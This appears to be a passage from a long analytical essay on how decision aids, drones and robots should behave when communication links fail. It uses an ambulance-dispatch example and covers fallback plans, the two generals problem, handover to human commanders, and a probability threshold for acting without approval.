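With a one-minute timeout, an aid that tested the three electronic means in turn would need three minutes to find that all had failed. Testing them together would take one minute but put three transmitters on the air, and McFarlane himself warns that "emissions equals target". A post that is hiding may have to test them in turn. A PACE plan also remains useful for people, who need to know where to look for a message when the software has no working route left.

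### Temporary and lasting damage

Chan and colleagues recommend that once a unit has detected a break, it should judge whether the damage is reversible. The unit can often get round temporary jamming by changing frequency or route, while a destroyed relay needs a replacement or an entirely new path. If an outage is likely to be short, the best response may be to carry on without the link until it returns.

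This judgement is partly a guess, because it is hard to tell from a silence how long it will last. The commander can reduce the guessing by setting times in advance. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend triggers such as taking a certain action, or sending someone to the control centre, if no message arrives within a set number of hours. At the medical post, a driver could carry a note to the commander after an hour of silence.

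Restoring command may also not require fully restoring the network. If the radio can no longer carry speech, a short text message is enough to send "serve both, hold one". Chan and colleagues mention automatic speech-to-text conversion for this reason.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two parties can't be certain that they share a plan if the link between them works only some of the time. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse this problem through a puzzle that Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

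General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A will not attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would be the one in doubt. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough for a joint attack. With no messages, B has not heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other must attack even if the message did not arrive. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

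The generals lack common knowledge of the plan, which requires that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of this knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* describes a further result from Halpern and Moses that, when communication is not guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication.

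The proof rules out certainty, but a high probability is often enough. If each transmission of an order has an 80% chance of arriving and the commander's radio sends it five times, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. That figure again assumes independent losses, whereas copies sent during a single burst of jamming may all be lost.

### When authority changes hands

Transferring authority between the commander and the aid raises the two generals' problem. Suppose the link has returned and the commander sends "I have the ambulances" to take back control. If the commander starts giving orders at once and the message never arrives, both will be dispatching the same three vehicles. If the commander waits for an acknowledgement, and the message arrives but the acknowledgement is lost, the aid will have stopped while the commander is still waiting, so nobody will be dispatching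 them. Adding more acknowledgements would not remove the doubt, because the last one could also be lost.

The designer therefore has to choose between an overlap, when both the commander and the algorithm are in charge, and a gap, when neither is. An overlap could send two ambulances to one casualty or give a driver contradictory orders, though a rule that drivers obey the commander would limit the harm. A gap leaves the wounded waiting for an ambulance. An overlap is probably better for ambulances, and a gap is probably better for weapons because an unwanted shot can't be recalled.

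Agreeing on a time beforehand avoids some of this difficulty because it needs no message when the link fails. The ambulance delegation expires four hours after the link fails, but the two sides may date the failure differently. If the commander's radio stops transmitting at 14:20 but still receives, the aid starts counting from 14:20, while the commander keeps receiving heartbeats from the post. A fixed expiry time, such as 18:30, would be safer. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a couple of seconds a day, which doesn't matter for ambulances. Halpern and Moses show that parties can often achieve this weaker kind of coordination, in which they act within a known interval of each other.

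The aid should also add "acting alone since 14:21" to its heartbeats when the delegation starts. In this one-way failure, the commander would at least learn that the aid had taken over.

### Checking messages when the link returns

One heartbeat is weak evidence that a link is back, and if the aid treated it as proof, authority could pass back and forth several times an hour. Requiring ten heartbeats in a row would be too strict, because at 20% independent loss that would take an average of 42 heartbeats, or about seven minutes. Three in a row would take about 48 seconds on average. The network software may add further delay, since *Effective C2 Comms to the Tactical Edge* (Rohrer, 2018) describes ordinary internet connections that respond to each outage with timeouts and repeated login requests.

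The next task is to establish who is sending. An enemy who has blocked the commander's signal for an hour has a good opportunity to stop jamming and impersonate the commander, because the post is expecting a call. The usual protection is an authentication code, a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the results differ. The code should also cover the serial number and the time of sending. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order to send two ambulances north and replay it later.

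A valid code shows that the sender has the key, but the sender could be an enemy with a captured radio. After a long outage, a medic who knows the commander could ask the sender a question whose answer isn't stored on the radio. This would take less than a minute and would work even if the aid's computer had failed.

A genuine message can still do harm if it is old. Some networks for broken links deliver messages late by design. They use store-carry-forward, in which each device holds a message until it meets another device that can take it further. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) cites NASA's use of this principle for deep-space links.

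At 14:25 the commander sends "two north" by radio, and at 14:40 "north road closed, send none" by satellite phone. The second order arrives first. If the software follows whichever order arrived last, it will send two ambulances onto the closed road. It should follow the order sent later and ignore the other.

Each order should also state when it expires. If an order to send two ambulances north by 14:45 arrives at 15:10, the aid should discard it and tell the commander that nobody carried it out. Otherwise the commander would believe that the ambulances had gone.

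A recent order can still be based on outdated information. The commander may send "release the last ambulance" at 15:09 without knowing that the aid has already sent the other two to a different point. To catch this, each order could include the number of the last report the commander had read. If the aid has dispatched anything since that report, it would prompt the commander to confirm the order.

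### Reconciling two pictures

During the outage, the post and the commander have each recorded events that the other missed. The aid has logged dispatches and casualty reports, while the commander may have learned from headquarters that a road is closed. Most of these entries can go into one shared record. Chan and colleagues stress that each entry needs a timestamp, because position reports in the wrong order could show a unit moving in a direction it never took.

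Conflicting entries are harder to resolve. At 15:00 the commander may have written "four waiting in the north" from memory of a report at 14:10, while a driver counted one there at 14:50. The commander's entry is newer but relies on an older observation. The record should therefore show the time of each observation as well as the time it was entered. If two observations still conflict, the software should show both and let a person ask the driver.

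The link may fail again at any moment, so the order in which data is sent also matters. Chan and colleagues recommend sending crucial data before data that is merely urgent. For the ambulances, the crucial data is where the vehicles are, who is still waiting and which journeys are about to start. The full log that the delegation requires can follow.

### Briefing the commander

The ambulance delegation ends as soon as the commander replies. But the first reply may be "say again?", from a commander who doesn't yet know where the ambulances are. The aid would then stop dispatching before anyone else could sensibly take over.

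Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the difficulty of taking over from automation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. This loss of understanding was smaller when people had kept more control, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the shift from active to passive work.

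The result suggests that a screen of current vehicle positions would not be enough to prepare the commander. The comparison is imperfect because Endsley and Kiris's participants had been watching the automation, whereas a commander who has been cut off has seen nothing. This probably makes the commander's gap in understanding larger but also easier to notice.

In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues used a driving simulator to study the handover from automation to driver. Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. They did better when it switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road. Steering is a simpler skill than command, so these times don't show how long an ambulance commander would need. The benefit of a predictable handover is more likely to apply to command,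 and the commander and the aid could schedule one a few minutes ahead.

The form of the briefing matters too. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), Mark St. John and colleagues compared ways of recovering from an interruption while monitoring aircraft. A sortable list of significant changes helped people more than a fast replay of what they had missed.

A briefing for the ambulance commander could therefore read: "We were out of contact from 14:20 to 15:10. Four patients have been collected from the north. Two are still waiting in the south, and one is urgent. Two ambulances are out and one is at the post. The first will be back at 15:20. Where should it go?" The closing question gives the commander a decision to work through before taking over, and the medic would know from a strange answer that part of the briefing had been unclear.

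The commander would then say "I have the ambulances from 15:20". Until 15:20, the aid would keep dispatching under the old delegation, which would still expire when originally set. If the link failed again halfway through the briefing, the commander would know that the aid was still in charge of the ambulances.

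## Choosing what the algorithm does while cut off

After enough missed heartbeats, the aid at the medical post treats contact with the commander as lost and switches to its fallback behaviour, which is arranged in advance. The ambulance commander chose this behaviour by writing a delegation that lets the aid keep dispatching for four hours. The table compares that choice with the main alternatives.

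| Fallback | At the medical post | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | No ambulance leaves | The outage is short and waiting does little harm | Harm builds up, or the stopping place is dangerous |
| Return to a safe place | Ambulances drive back to the post | The way back and the destination are still safe | The post has moved or come under fire |
| Complete the last order | An ambulance already sent north keeps going | The task is short and nearly done | The order has gone out of date and nobody can cancel it |
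| Follow a prepared contingency | The aid dispatches under its delegation | People foresaw the outage, and others need to know what the machine will do | The plan is old, or never reached the machine |
| Seek contact | A driver takes a note to the commander | The commander's answer is worth the journey | The search uses up time and a vehicle |
| Pass authority to a person on the spot | The senior medic orders journeys | The medic has time and local knowledge | The medic is busy, or knows no more than the aid |
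| Reduce the aid to advice | The aid proposes and a person decides | Mistakes are hard to undo | Nobody present may act on the advice |

### Stopping and waiting

A machine that stops loses time, though stopping can seem cautious because the machine makes no new mistakes of its own. The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge showed this loss of time in June 2015. Teams had an hour to guide a robot through eight tasks in a mock disaster site, three mainly about moving and five about handling objects, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper by one of the teams.

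DARPA degraded the links on purpose. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) describes how the connection at the December 2013 trials alternated every minute between good and bad. The rate dropped from 1 megabit to 100 kilobits a second in the bad minutes, and the delay each way rose from 50 to 500 milliseconds, so an operator waited at least a second to see the effect of a command.

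Communications were more restricted in the finals. A slow link of 9,600 bits a second was always available, but indoors the fast link worked for only about a second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take 83 seconds to send over the slow link, so operators who wanted to see the robot's surroundings in detail usually had to wait for the fast one.

Team IHMC, from a Florida research institute, came second. Its operators helped the robot locate objects, which slowed the runs because they had to wait through several blackouts, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). If each of the eight tasks needed five fresh images, with an average wait of 15 seconds for each, waiting would take ten minutes of the hour. IHMC's current robot goes through doors in tens of seconds with little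 operator attention, although better hardware and 11 years of other work also contributed.

The teams lost only points by waiting, because nothing in the mock site got worse while a robot stood still. On a real road, a stopped vehicle can be a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars can cross such junctions by themselves but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers. Stopping was reasonable for each car alone, but many stopped cars made the streets harder for everyone to use, including emergency services.

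An ambulance that stops on a shelled road is in more danger than one that keeps moving in either direction. Wounded people also get worse while the vehicles wait. If vehicles always halt when they lose contact, an enemy with a jammer can choose where they halt. Holding is therefore a poor first response for a vehicle already on the road, but a good one for vehicles parked at the post, at least for a few minutes.

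### Returning to a safe place

Aircraft can't stop for long, because even a hovering helicopter burns fuel. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires operators of uncrewed aircraft to plan for a lost link. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) counts a control link as lost if either commands to the aircraft or status reports from it stop getting through.

The FAA's instructions to air traffic controllers, reproduced in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, list what a lost-link procedure should contain at a minimum: the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft. The details differ between aircraft, so the flight's authorisation includes them, and controllers must have them in the simplest form available. An aircraft that has lost its link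 can transmit the code 7400 so that a controller knows to look up its procedure.

The plan is useful because other people can act on it. A controller who knows where the aircraft will turn can move other traffic out of the way, given enough time. After running simulations with controllers, FAA researchers suggested giving them the lost-link information within two minutes and having the aircraft make no turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route. An aircraft flying at 200 kilometres an hour would then continue for up to 20 kilometres before turning. The controller would have no time to clear a path if the aircraft headed straight home, although that may seem the safest response.

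On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its program should have brought it back to base (FlightGlobal, 2010), but it flew northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed it at a nearby airfield.

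The helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington when its operators recovered it. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts the time without contact at about 20 minutes, while Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) puts it at more than half an hour. The helicopter alerted air traffic controllers that it had lost its link, and the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA throughout.

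The Navy's investigators found a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft ignore its preprogrammed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, so it dropped the routine and flew on. This detail is second-hand but plausible. The fallback might have worked if the link had stayed down. A single command could have cancelled it without the link staying up long enough for the operators to steer.

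A designer can guard against this by keeping a fallback running until someone explicitly ends it over a link that has passed the checks for restored contact. At the medical post, a fragment of an old message should not cancel the delegation and leave three ambulances without instructions.

The Fire Scout's fallback was also more than a rarely used emergency feature. In 2011, according to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's chief operational tester found that the aircraft had failed to complete more than half of its missions in training and from a warship, largely because of link problems. Navy officials rejected much of the review.

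A return can also fail at the landing. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes a Fire Scout that came back to the frigate USS Simpson after a patrol but couldn't lock on to the ship's automatic landing system. After several attempts, the operators moved it a safe distance away and ended the flight in the sea. They could do this because their link worked. A helicopter returning with no link would need an instruction for the same situation, which is why the FAA's list includes places to end a flight.

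### Completing the last order

An ambulance driver who loses radio contact halfway to the northern point would normally keep going, because the order is recent, patients are waiting, and turning back would waste the journey. Software can do the same if the order contains everything it needs to finish the task.

Having the algorithm continue its last order fails if carrying out that order still depended partly on a person's skill. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, describes the loss of an MQ-9, a large remotely piloted aircraft, during take-off. The aircraft was drifting left, and its pilot had just corrected the drift when the link that carried its status back to the ground failed. The MQ-9's software continues a take-off without the pilot past certain points, and it took over once the aircraft exceeded 50 knots and no longer detected a control signal. The take-off had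 depended on the pilot to keep correcting the steering. Without those corrections, the aircraft continued to drift, left the runway, hit a sign and was destroyed by fire.

Robots did better at continuing their task while cut off in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves, where rock blocks radio, to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins of survivors. In the 60-minute final, teams scored a point for each of 40 objects they identified correctly and located to within five metres. To push teams towards autonomy, the rules allowed only one person per team to communicate with the robots, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

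Team MARBLE built robots that kept exploring when they couldn't reach the supervisor or one another. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the supervisor intervened only five times in the final. MARBLE came third with 18 points, while CERBERUS and a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, each scored 23. These scores show that robots can do useful work underground with little direction, but they don't isolate the effect of continuing to explore while cut off, because the teams also had different sensors, robots and operators.

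The CSIRO team later tried to measure how much human direction adds. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran six pairs of 30-minute searches on an outdoor course with 16 hidden objects. An expert operator could direct the robots in the first search of each pair, but could only confirm what the robots had found in the second. The robots found 90 of 96 objects with direction and 81 without it.

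Most of the difference came from a single pair, in which the directed robots found 14 objects and the undirected ones found seven. The undirected robots failed to get past an obstacle that had narrowed a passage. The gap was two objects or fewer in four of the other pairs and three in the fifth. A cut-off machine may therefore perform almost as well as a supervised one until it meets a difficulty it can't handle, so its average performance is a poor guide to its worst performance.

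The experiment favoured the robots in one respect, because the researchers had placed radio relays around the course. The robots' object detectors raised so many false alarms that a person had to check every finding, even when the robots searched by themselves. If the link had been cut, the undirected robots could have found 81 objects and reported none of them. The study also had only two operators, both with about 100 runs of experience. A less skilled operator might have added less. One of the two described an earlier cave run in which taking over from the software had caused robots to roll over and break.

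### Following a prepared plan

A contingency plan prepared in advance can include choices that the last order leaves out, but the machine has to hold the right version. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes how an MQ-9 crashed on 6 May 2017 while following a plan meant for an earlier part of its flight.

One crew had flown the mission over a satellite link, and a second crew at the airfield took over to land the aircraft. Each crew prepares its own emergency mission, which tells the aircraft where to go if it loses its control signal. The airfield crew's pilot tried to send the new plan and saw "Emergency Mission Transmitting" on a display, but the aircraft never received the plan. The crew then turned off the modem through which the first crew could have regained control, a common practice that freed the first crew for other work.

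About 20 minutes later, interference from another MQ-9, which was transmitting at high power on the ground, cut off everything the landing aircraft was sending. The crew could still transmit to it but couldn't see what it was doing. Following their procedure, they switched off their signal so that the aircraft would start its emergency mission. It started the first crew's mission and flew away from the airfield with its transmitters disabled. The mission included waypoints that the first crew hadn't deleted, and the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly through them and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the airfield crew lost sight of it. The crash cost $10.3 million, and no injuries were reported.

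The crew's decision to cut the link would have been sensible if the aircraft had received their plan. Their display had shown that the plan was being sent, and the pilot took this as evidence that it had arrived. As with the two generals, the sender can't tell whether a message has arrived without a reply. The aircraft could have sent back the plan's number and first waypoint for the crew to compare with their own.

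The ambulance commander can easily get the same protection if the aid's heartbeats include the version number of the delegation it holds. A commander who has just issued version 4 would then notice that the post is still acknowledging version 3. If the link fails before version 4 arrives, the commander at least knows which instructions the ambulances are following.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the strongest practical demand for machines that can finish a task without a communications link. Pilots there usually steer small drones by the picture from an onboard camera. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of London's Royal United Services Institute estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian attack drones flown this way failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill.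 Jamming was only one cause, along with weather, broken equipment and mistakes.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones that navigate by themselves engage their targets in about 70% to 80% of attempts, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that need constant manual control. At the middle of each range, a success would take an average of 1.3 drones instead of 6.7. These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, and conditions changed from month to month as both sides adapted. They also don't show whether the target was still the right one when the drone reached it.

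After its attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some drones that had lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route. The service had reason to advertise its technology. By its account, people chose the targets and planned the routes beforehand, so the software only carried out an existing order.

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) argues that human-machine teams can be a step towards full autonomy, since they already need some autonomy when time is short. A force that has bought software to finish interrupted tasks can later use the same software to start new ones.

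For some missions, though, a better link may remove the need for more autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but the pilot keeps control until the end.

### Seeking contact

A cut-off machine can also try to restore contact. CSIRO's robots in the Subterranean Challenge did this as a regular task. When they had data to deliver, they drove towards the base until they had uploaded it and downloaded anything new. They also copied data to one another when they met, so one robot could make the journey for several.

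This suits a search, because finding a survivor helps only if the robot reports it. But a robot driving 300 metres back at walking pace loses about ten minutes on the round trip, a sixth of the run. Robots can spend less time travelling by dropping small radio relays as they go. *CERBERUS* (2022) lists robot-deployed communications among that team's main development priorities. CSIRO's robots also carried relays, but placing them was complicated enough that an operator had to order each drop. The robots could therefore extend the network only while still connected to it.

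At the medical post, the commander might tell the aid to send a driver with a note after an hour. The journey takes one ambulance away, and the existing delegation requires another to stay at the post, which leaves one for both collection points. Sending the note is worthwhile if the commander can answer a question that affects many journeys, such as whether the northern road is open, but probably not if the note only reports that everything is going to plan.

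### Passing authority to a person on the spot

The Fire Scout's operators recovered their helicopter by moving to another control station. The MQ-9's original crew might have done the same in 2017, but the airfield crew had switched off the modem needed to reconnect. Whoever takes over needs a working link to the machine, and the senior medic at the post has one because the computer is within reach.

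The medic has little attention to spare. Robinson and colleagues found that operators who were directing robots took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a new finding, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only confirm findings. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Practice may explain part of the gap, since the operators always did the confirm-only search second. But they also rated directing the robots as significantly more demanding, even though they had no patients to treat.

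Teams in the Subterranean Challenge found ways to reduce the operator's workload. In Team Explorer, colleagues reminded the operator of tasks to complete, while Team CoSTAR used a software "copilot" that scheduled tasks for the operator and the robots together, according to *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024). The ambulance aid could similarly hold its questions until a vehicle is ready to leave, then ask the medic for a yes or no.

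The effect of reducing the aid to advice depends on who may act on that advice. Under the ambulance delegation, after four hours the aid may only propose journeys and the medic may only stop them, so nobody at the post may send an ambulance. The commander meant to return the decision to human judgement, but the effect is an order to stop and hold. Adding "the senior medic may approve the aid's proposals after expiry" would fix this.

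The commander can combine these fallbacks in order. When the heartbeats first stop, vehicles on the road complete their journeys and the rest wait while the aid tries the other radios. If every radio fails, the aid dispatches vehicles under the delegation. After an hour, a driver carries a note if a vehicle can be spared. After four hours, the medic makes the decisions with advice from the aid.

### Working with a smaller model and old data

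A decision aid that has lost its connection to a data centre can still do any calculation the local computer can handle. Choosing among ten assignments takes almost no computing power. Turning a medic's hurried speech into figures takes much more, so the post might keep a small language model on its own computer for outages. It would probably make more mistakes than the remote model, and possibly different ones.

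The post should therefore show which model produced a figure. The local model's confidence figures need a separate check, because a good record for the remote model is not evidence that the local one is reliable. Where a mistake would be serious, the software could ask the medic to confirm the number of wounded, much as CSIRO's operators checked what their robots' detectors had found. A form with boxes for place, number, urgency and time would avoid the need for a language model.

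Old data is a harder problem because the calculation runs just as it would with new data. Suppose wounded soldiers arrive at the northern point at random, at an average of two an hour, and the last report counted four. The chance that nobody has arrived since then is e^(−2*t*), where *t* is the time in hours. It is 61% after 15 minutes, 37% after 30 minutes and 14% after an hour. After about 21 minutes, the count is more likely to be wrong than right, but the delegation allows the aid to act on it for 30 minutes.

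Some facts go out of date faster than others. A bridge that was standing this morning is probably still standing, but a casualty count may be out of date within minutes. A medic can keep the number of ambulances parked outside current by looking. A single age limit will be too strict for some facts and too loose for others, so the commander should set one for each kind of fact.

The limit can also cause the aid to neglect a point that has stopped reporting. Once the northern report is more than 30 minutes old, the aid may no longer act on it. If the software drops the report, the north appears to have no wounded and every available ambulance goes south, even though the northern point may be silent because its medics are overwhelmed. The display should show "North: no report since 14:10. Four wounded then, probably more now." The commander could also allow one ambulance to check on any point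 that has been silent for half an hour.

Each proposal should also show the time of the oldest observation that could change it. The aid can find that observation by rerunning the calculation with different values. If the aid recommends the same journey whether the north has three wounded or eight, the age of the count hardly matters, but if a ninth casualty would change the recommendation, the medic should know how old the count is. Warnings limited to such cases would be few enough for a busy medic to read.

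### When separated copies disagree

Suppose the commander also has a copy of the aid on a laptop, with a separate radio that reaches the drivers. Before the outage, both copies hold the same data. During the outage, the commander learns that the northern road is closed, while a truck driver tells the post that the number of wounded in the north has doubled. The commander's copy recommends sending nobody north, and the post's copy recommends sending two ambulances. Both copies calculated correctly from the data they had, as did the separated planning aids in McDowell and colleagues' invented battle.

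Copies can also disagree for avoidable reasons. They may run different versions of the software or break ties between equal assignments differently. A language model may give two answers to the same question. Designers can remove these causes by setting one software version for all copies before an operation, using an ordinary calculation instead of a language model to make assignments, and settling ties by a set rule, such as the lowest vehicle number. Any remaining disagreement shows that the copies have different information.

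No software can remove that last kind while the link is down. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of this in 2002, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. For example, two computers might keep a shared record of where each ambulance is. The link between them fails, and the first computer records that ambulance 2 has gone north. If somebody then asks the second computer where ambulance 2 is, it will be wrong if it answers from its own record, and it may never answer if it waits to hear from the first. A shared record therefore cannot both answer everyone while the link is down and guarantee that every answer is up to date.

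In the ambulance example, both copies might assign the same vehicle unless one stops assigning vehicles. The simplest solution is to divide the vehicles between them beforehand. If the post's copy controls ambulances 1 and 2 during an outage and the commander's copy controls ambulance 3, they can't send the same vehicle to two destinations. Both might still send an ambulance to the same casualty, and one copy might have an idle ambulance while the other has too few.

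A majority rule is another option. With a third copy at brigade headquarters, any two copies in contact with each other could assign vehicles, and the isolated one could only advise. This prevents two groups from assigning vehicles at once, but if all three copies lose contact, none can assign vehicles. The two connected copies may also have less of the relevant information. Their decision would stand even if they had no reports from the north and the isolated copy had the truck driver's news.

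An algorithm needs more protection against duplicated actions when they would do more harm. CSIRO's robots each worked out their own map and could take over one another's unfinished tasks, so two that were out of contact might search the same tunnel and waste a few minutes. But if two copies of an algorithm assign the last ambulance to different casualties, one casualty is left waiting for a vehicle that isn't coming.

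When the link returns, a person or program comparing the copies should first compare the information each one used. A compromise between "two north" and "none north" would send one ambulance down a closed road. If the post learns of the closure and the commander learns that the number of wounded has doubled, both copies may recommend a longer route that neither had evaluated. The person or program should also check the information when the copies agree, because two copies that started from the same outdated report will make the same mistake.

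## Setting how much the algorithm may decide under uncertainty

The ambulance commander's delegation lists the journeys the aid may order while it is cut off, but not how likely a journey must be to be the right one before the aid orders it. Suppose the aid estimates a 90% chance that an ambulance should go north. Sending it now risks a mistake that the commander would have prevented, while waiting for the radio delays the patient's care. Waiting makes more sense if contact is likely to return soon or a mistake would be grave, and less if the patient is getting worse quickly. A short calculation combines these considerations into a single probability threshold for acting.

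### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, meaning that a commander who knew all the facts would approve it. A right action brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one causes a loss *L*. On average, acting now is worth:

pB − (1 − p)L

To value waiting, suppose that the benefit decays at a rate *d*, so that B × e^(−dt) remains after *t* hours. Suppose also that contact returns at a constant rate *r*, which makes the average outage 1/*r* hours long. Averaged over outages of every length, the share of the benefit that survives until contact returns is:

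D = r/(r + d)

If the restored commander approves every right action and blocks every wrong one, waiting is worth *pBD*. It has no loss term because wrong actions never happen. Acting is better when pB − (1 − p)L is greater than pBD, which rearranges to:

p/(1 − p) > L/(B(1 − D))

The left side is the odds that the action is correct. On the right side, B(1 − D) is the average benefit lost by waiting when the action is correct. The aid should act alone only if the odds exceed the ratio of the possible loss to that lost benefit.

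### Thresholds for the ambulances

As an illustration, suppose collecting a patient is worth 10 units and *d* is 1 per hour, so a patient who waits an hour loses 63% of the benefit. A loss of 40 might represent sending a crew down a road that may be under fire, and a loss of 5 might represent a wasted trip on a safe road. The table gives the lowest *p* at which the aid should act.

| Loss if wrong | Average outage of 20 minutes | Average outage of 3 hours | Contact never returns |
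|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An aid that is 90% sure a journey is right should therefore send the ambulance down the dangerous road in a long outage but not in a short one. It should send the ambulance down the safe road in either. In the three-hour outage, it should do so even when the journey is more likely to be wrong than right. The aid should still be somewhat cautious if contact never returns, because acting has to be better than doing nothing.

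Under these assumptions, a compromise in which the aid waits for a set time and then acts is never the best plan. On the dangerous road, with a 20-minute average outage and *p* at 0.95, going at once is worth 7.5 units, waiting for the commander is worth 7.1, and waiting half an hour and then going is worth only 7.0. After half an hour the patient has less to gain, but the possible loss is still 40.

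A deadline changes this. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, in which each moment of delay adds to the harm, from a deadline, before which delay does little or no harm. Suppose the patient's benefit stays at 10 for an hour and then drops to zero, with *p* at 0.9 and the same short outage. Going at once is worth 5 units, and waiting for the commander is worth 8.6. Waiting, then going just before the hour ends if nobody has answered, is worth 8.8. A timeout is therefore more suitable when the surgeon leaves at six o'clock than when the patient is bleeding steadily.

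### A fallible commander and a reversible first step

Real commanders sometimes reject good proposals and approve bad ones. If the commander approves a right action with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *e*, the condition for acting becomes:

p/(1 − p) > L(1 − e)/(B(1 − aD))

With *a* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.2, the threshold for the dangerous road falls from 0.94 to 0.91 in the short outage and from 0.84 to 0.81 in the long one. The thresholds fall because the commander's answer is less valuable, so waiting for it gains less. Briefing the commander after the outage adds to the delay, and ten minutes of it lowers the short-outage threshold for a perfect commander from 0.94 to 0.92.

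These changes are small, and a designer should be wary of making them larger. Someone could make the aid act more often by assuming that the commander decides poorly. The figures for *a* and *e* should therefore come from a record of the commander's actual decisions, including cases in which the commander knew something the aid didn't.

The aid may also have an option between going and staying. Suppose the roads north and south divide ten minutes from the post. The aid could send an ambulance to the fork to wait for the commander's decision, and the driver could undo this move by turning round. With *p* at 0.9, a loss of 40 and a 20-minute average outage, going all the way is worth 5 units, waiting at the post 6.75 and waiting at the fork 7.6, before subtracting the drawbacks of the move. Moving to the fork is worthwhile if those drawbacks, which are fuel use, danger to the crew and the vehicle's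 absence from the post, total less than about 0.9 units.

If waiting at the fork does almost no harm, the threshold for driving on without approval rises from 0.94 to 0.96, because waiting is then a better alternative. The delegation would have to change to permit waiting there, since it allows ambulances to be sent only to the two collection points.

### Ageing data and lengthening silence

The aid cannot determine at the start whether an outage will be short or long. Suppose half of all outages are a short type that averages 20 minutes and half are a long type that averages three hours. Few of the short type last an hour, so after an hour of silence the chance that this is a long one has risen from 50% to about 94%. If a new casualty report arrives then, the threshold for using the dangerous road is 0.85, down from 0.89 when the outage began.

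For a patient who has been waiting the whole time, the threshold rises instead, from 0.89 to 0.94, because most of the benefit has gone. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe the same effect in Protos, a program that decided how long to keep calculating before it recommended an emergency treatment. As the benefit of a dangerous breathing treatment decayed, a higher probability of illness was needed to justify it. In one case, Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds, but it took 40 when Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful in the model.

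The aid's confidence falls as its data gets older. Suppose it starts with 95% confidence that the northern road is safe, and loses a tenth of that confidence every hour without news. Its confidence falls below the threshold for new casualties after a little over an hour. The delegation's four-hour limit would be much too long for this road, though a report from a returning driver would raise the confidence again.

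### Rejecting and deferring

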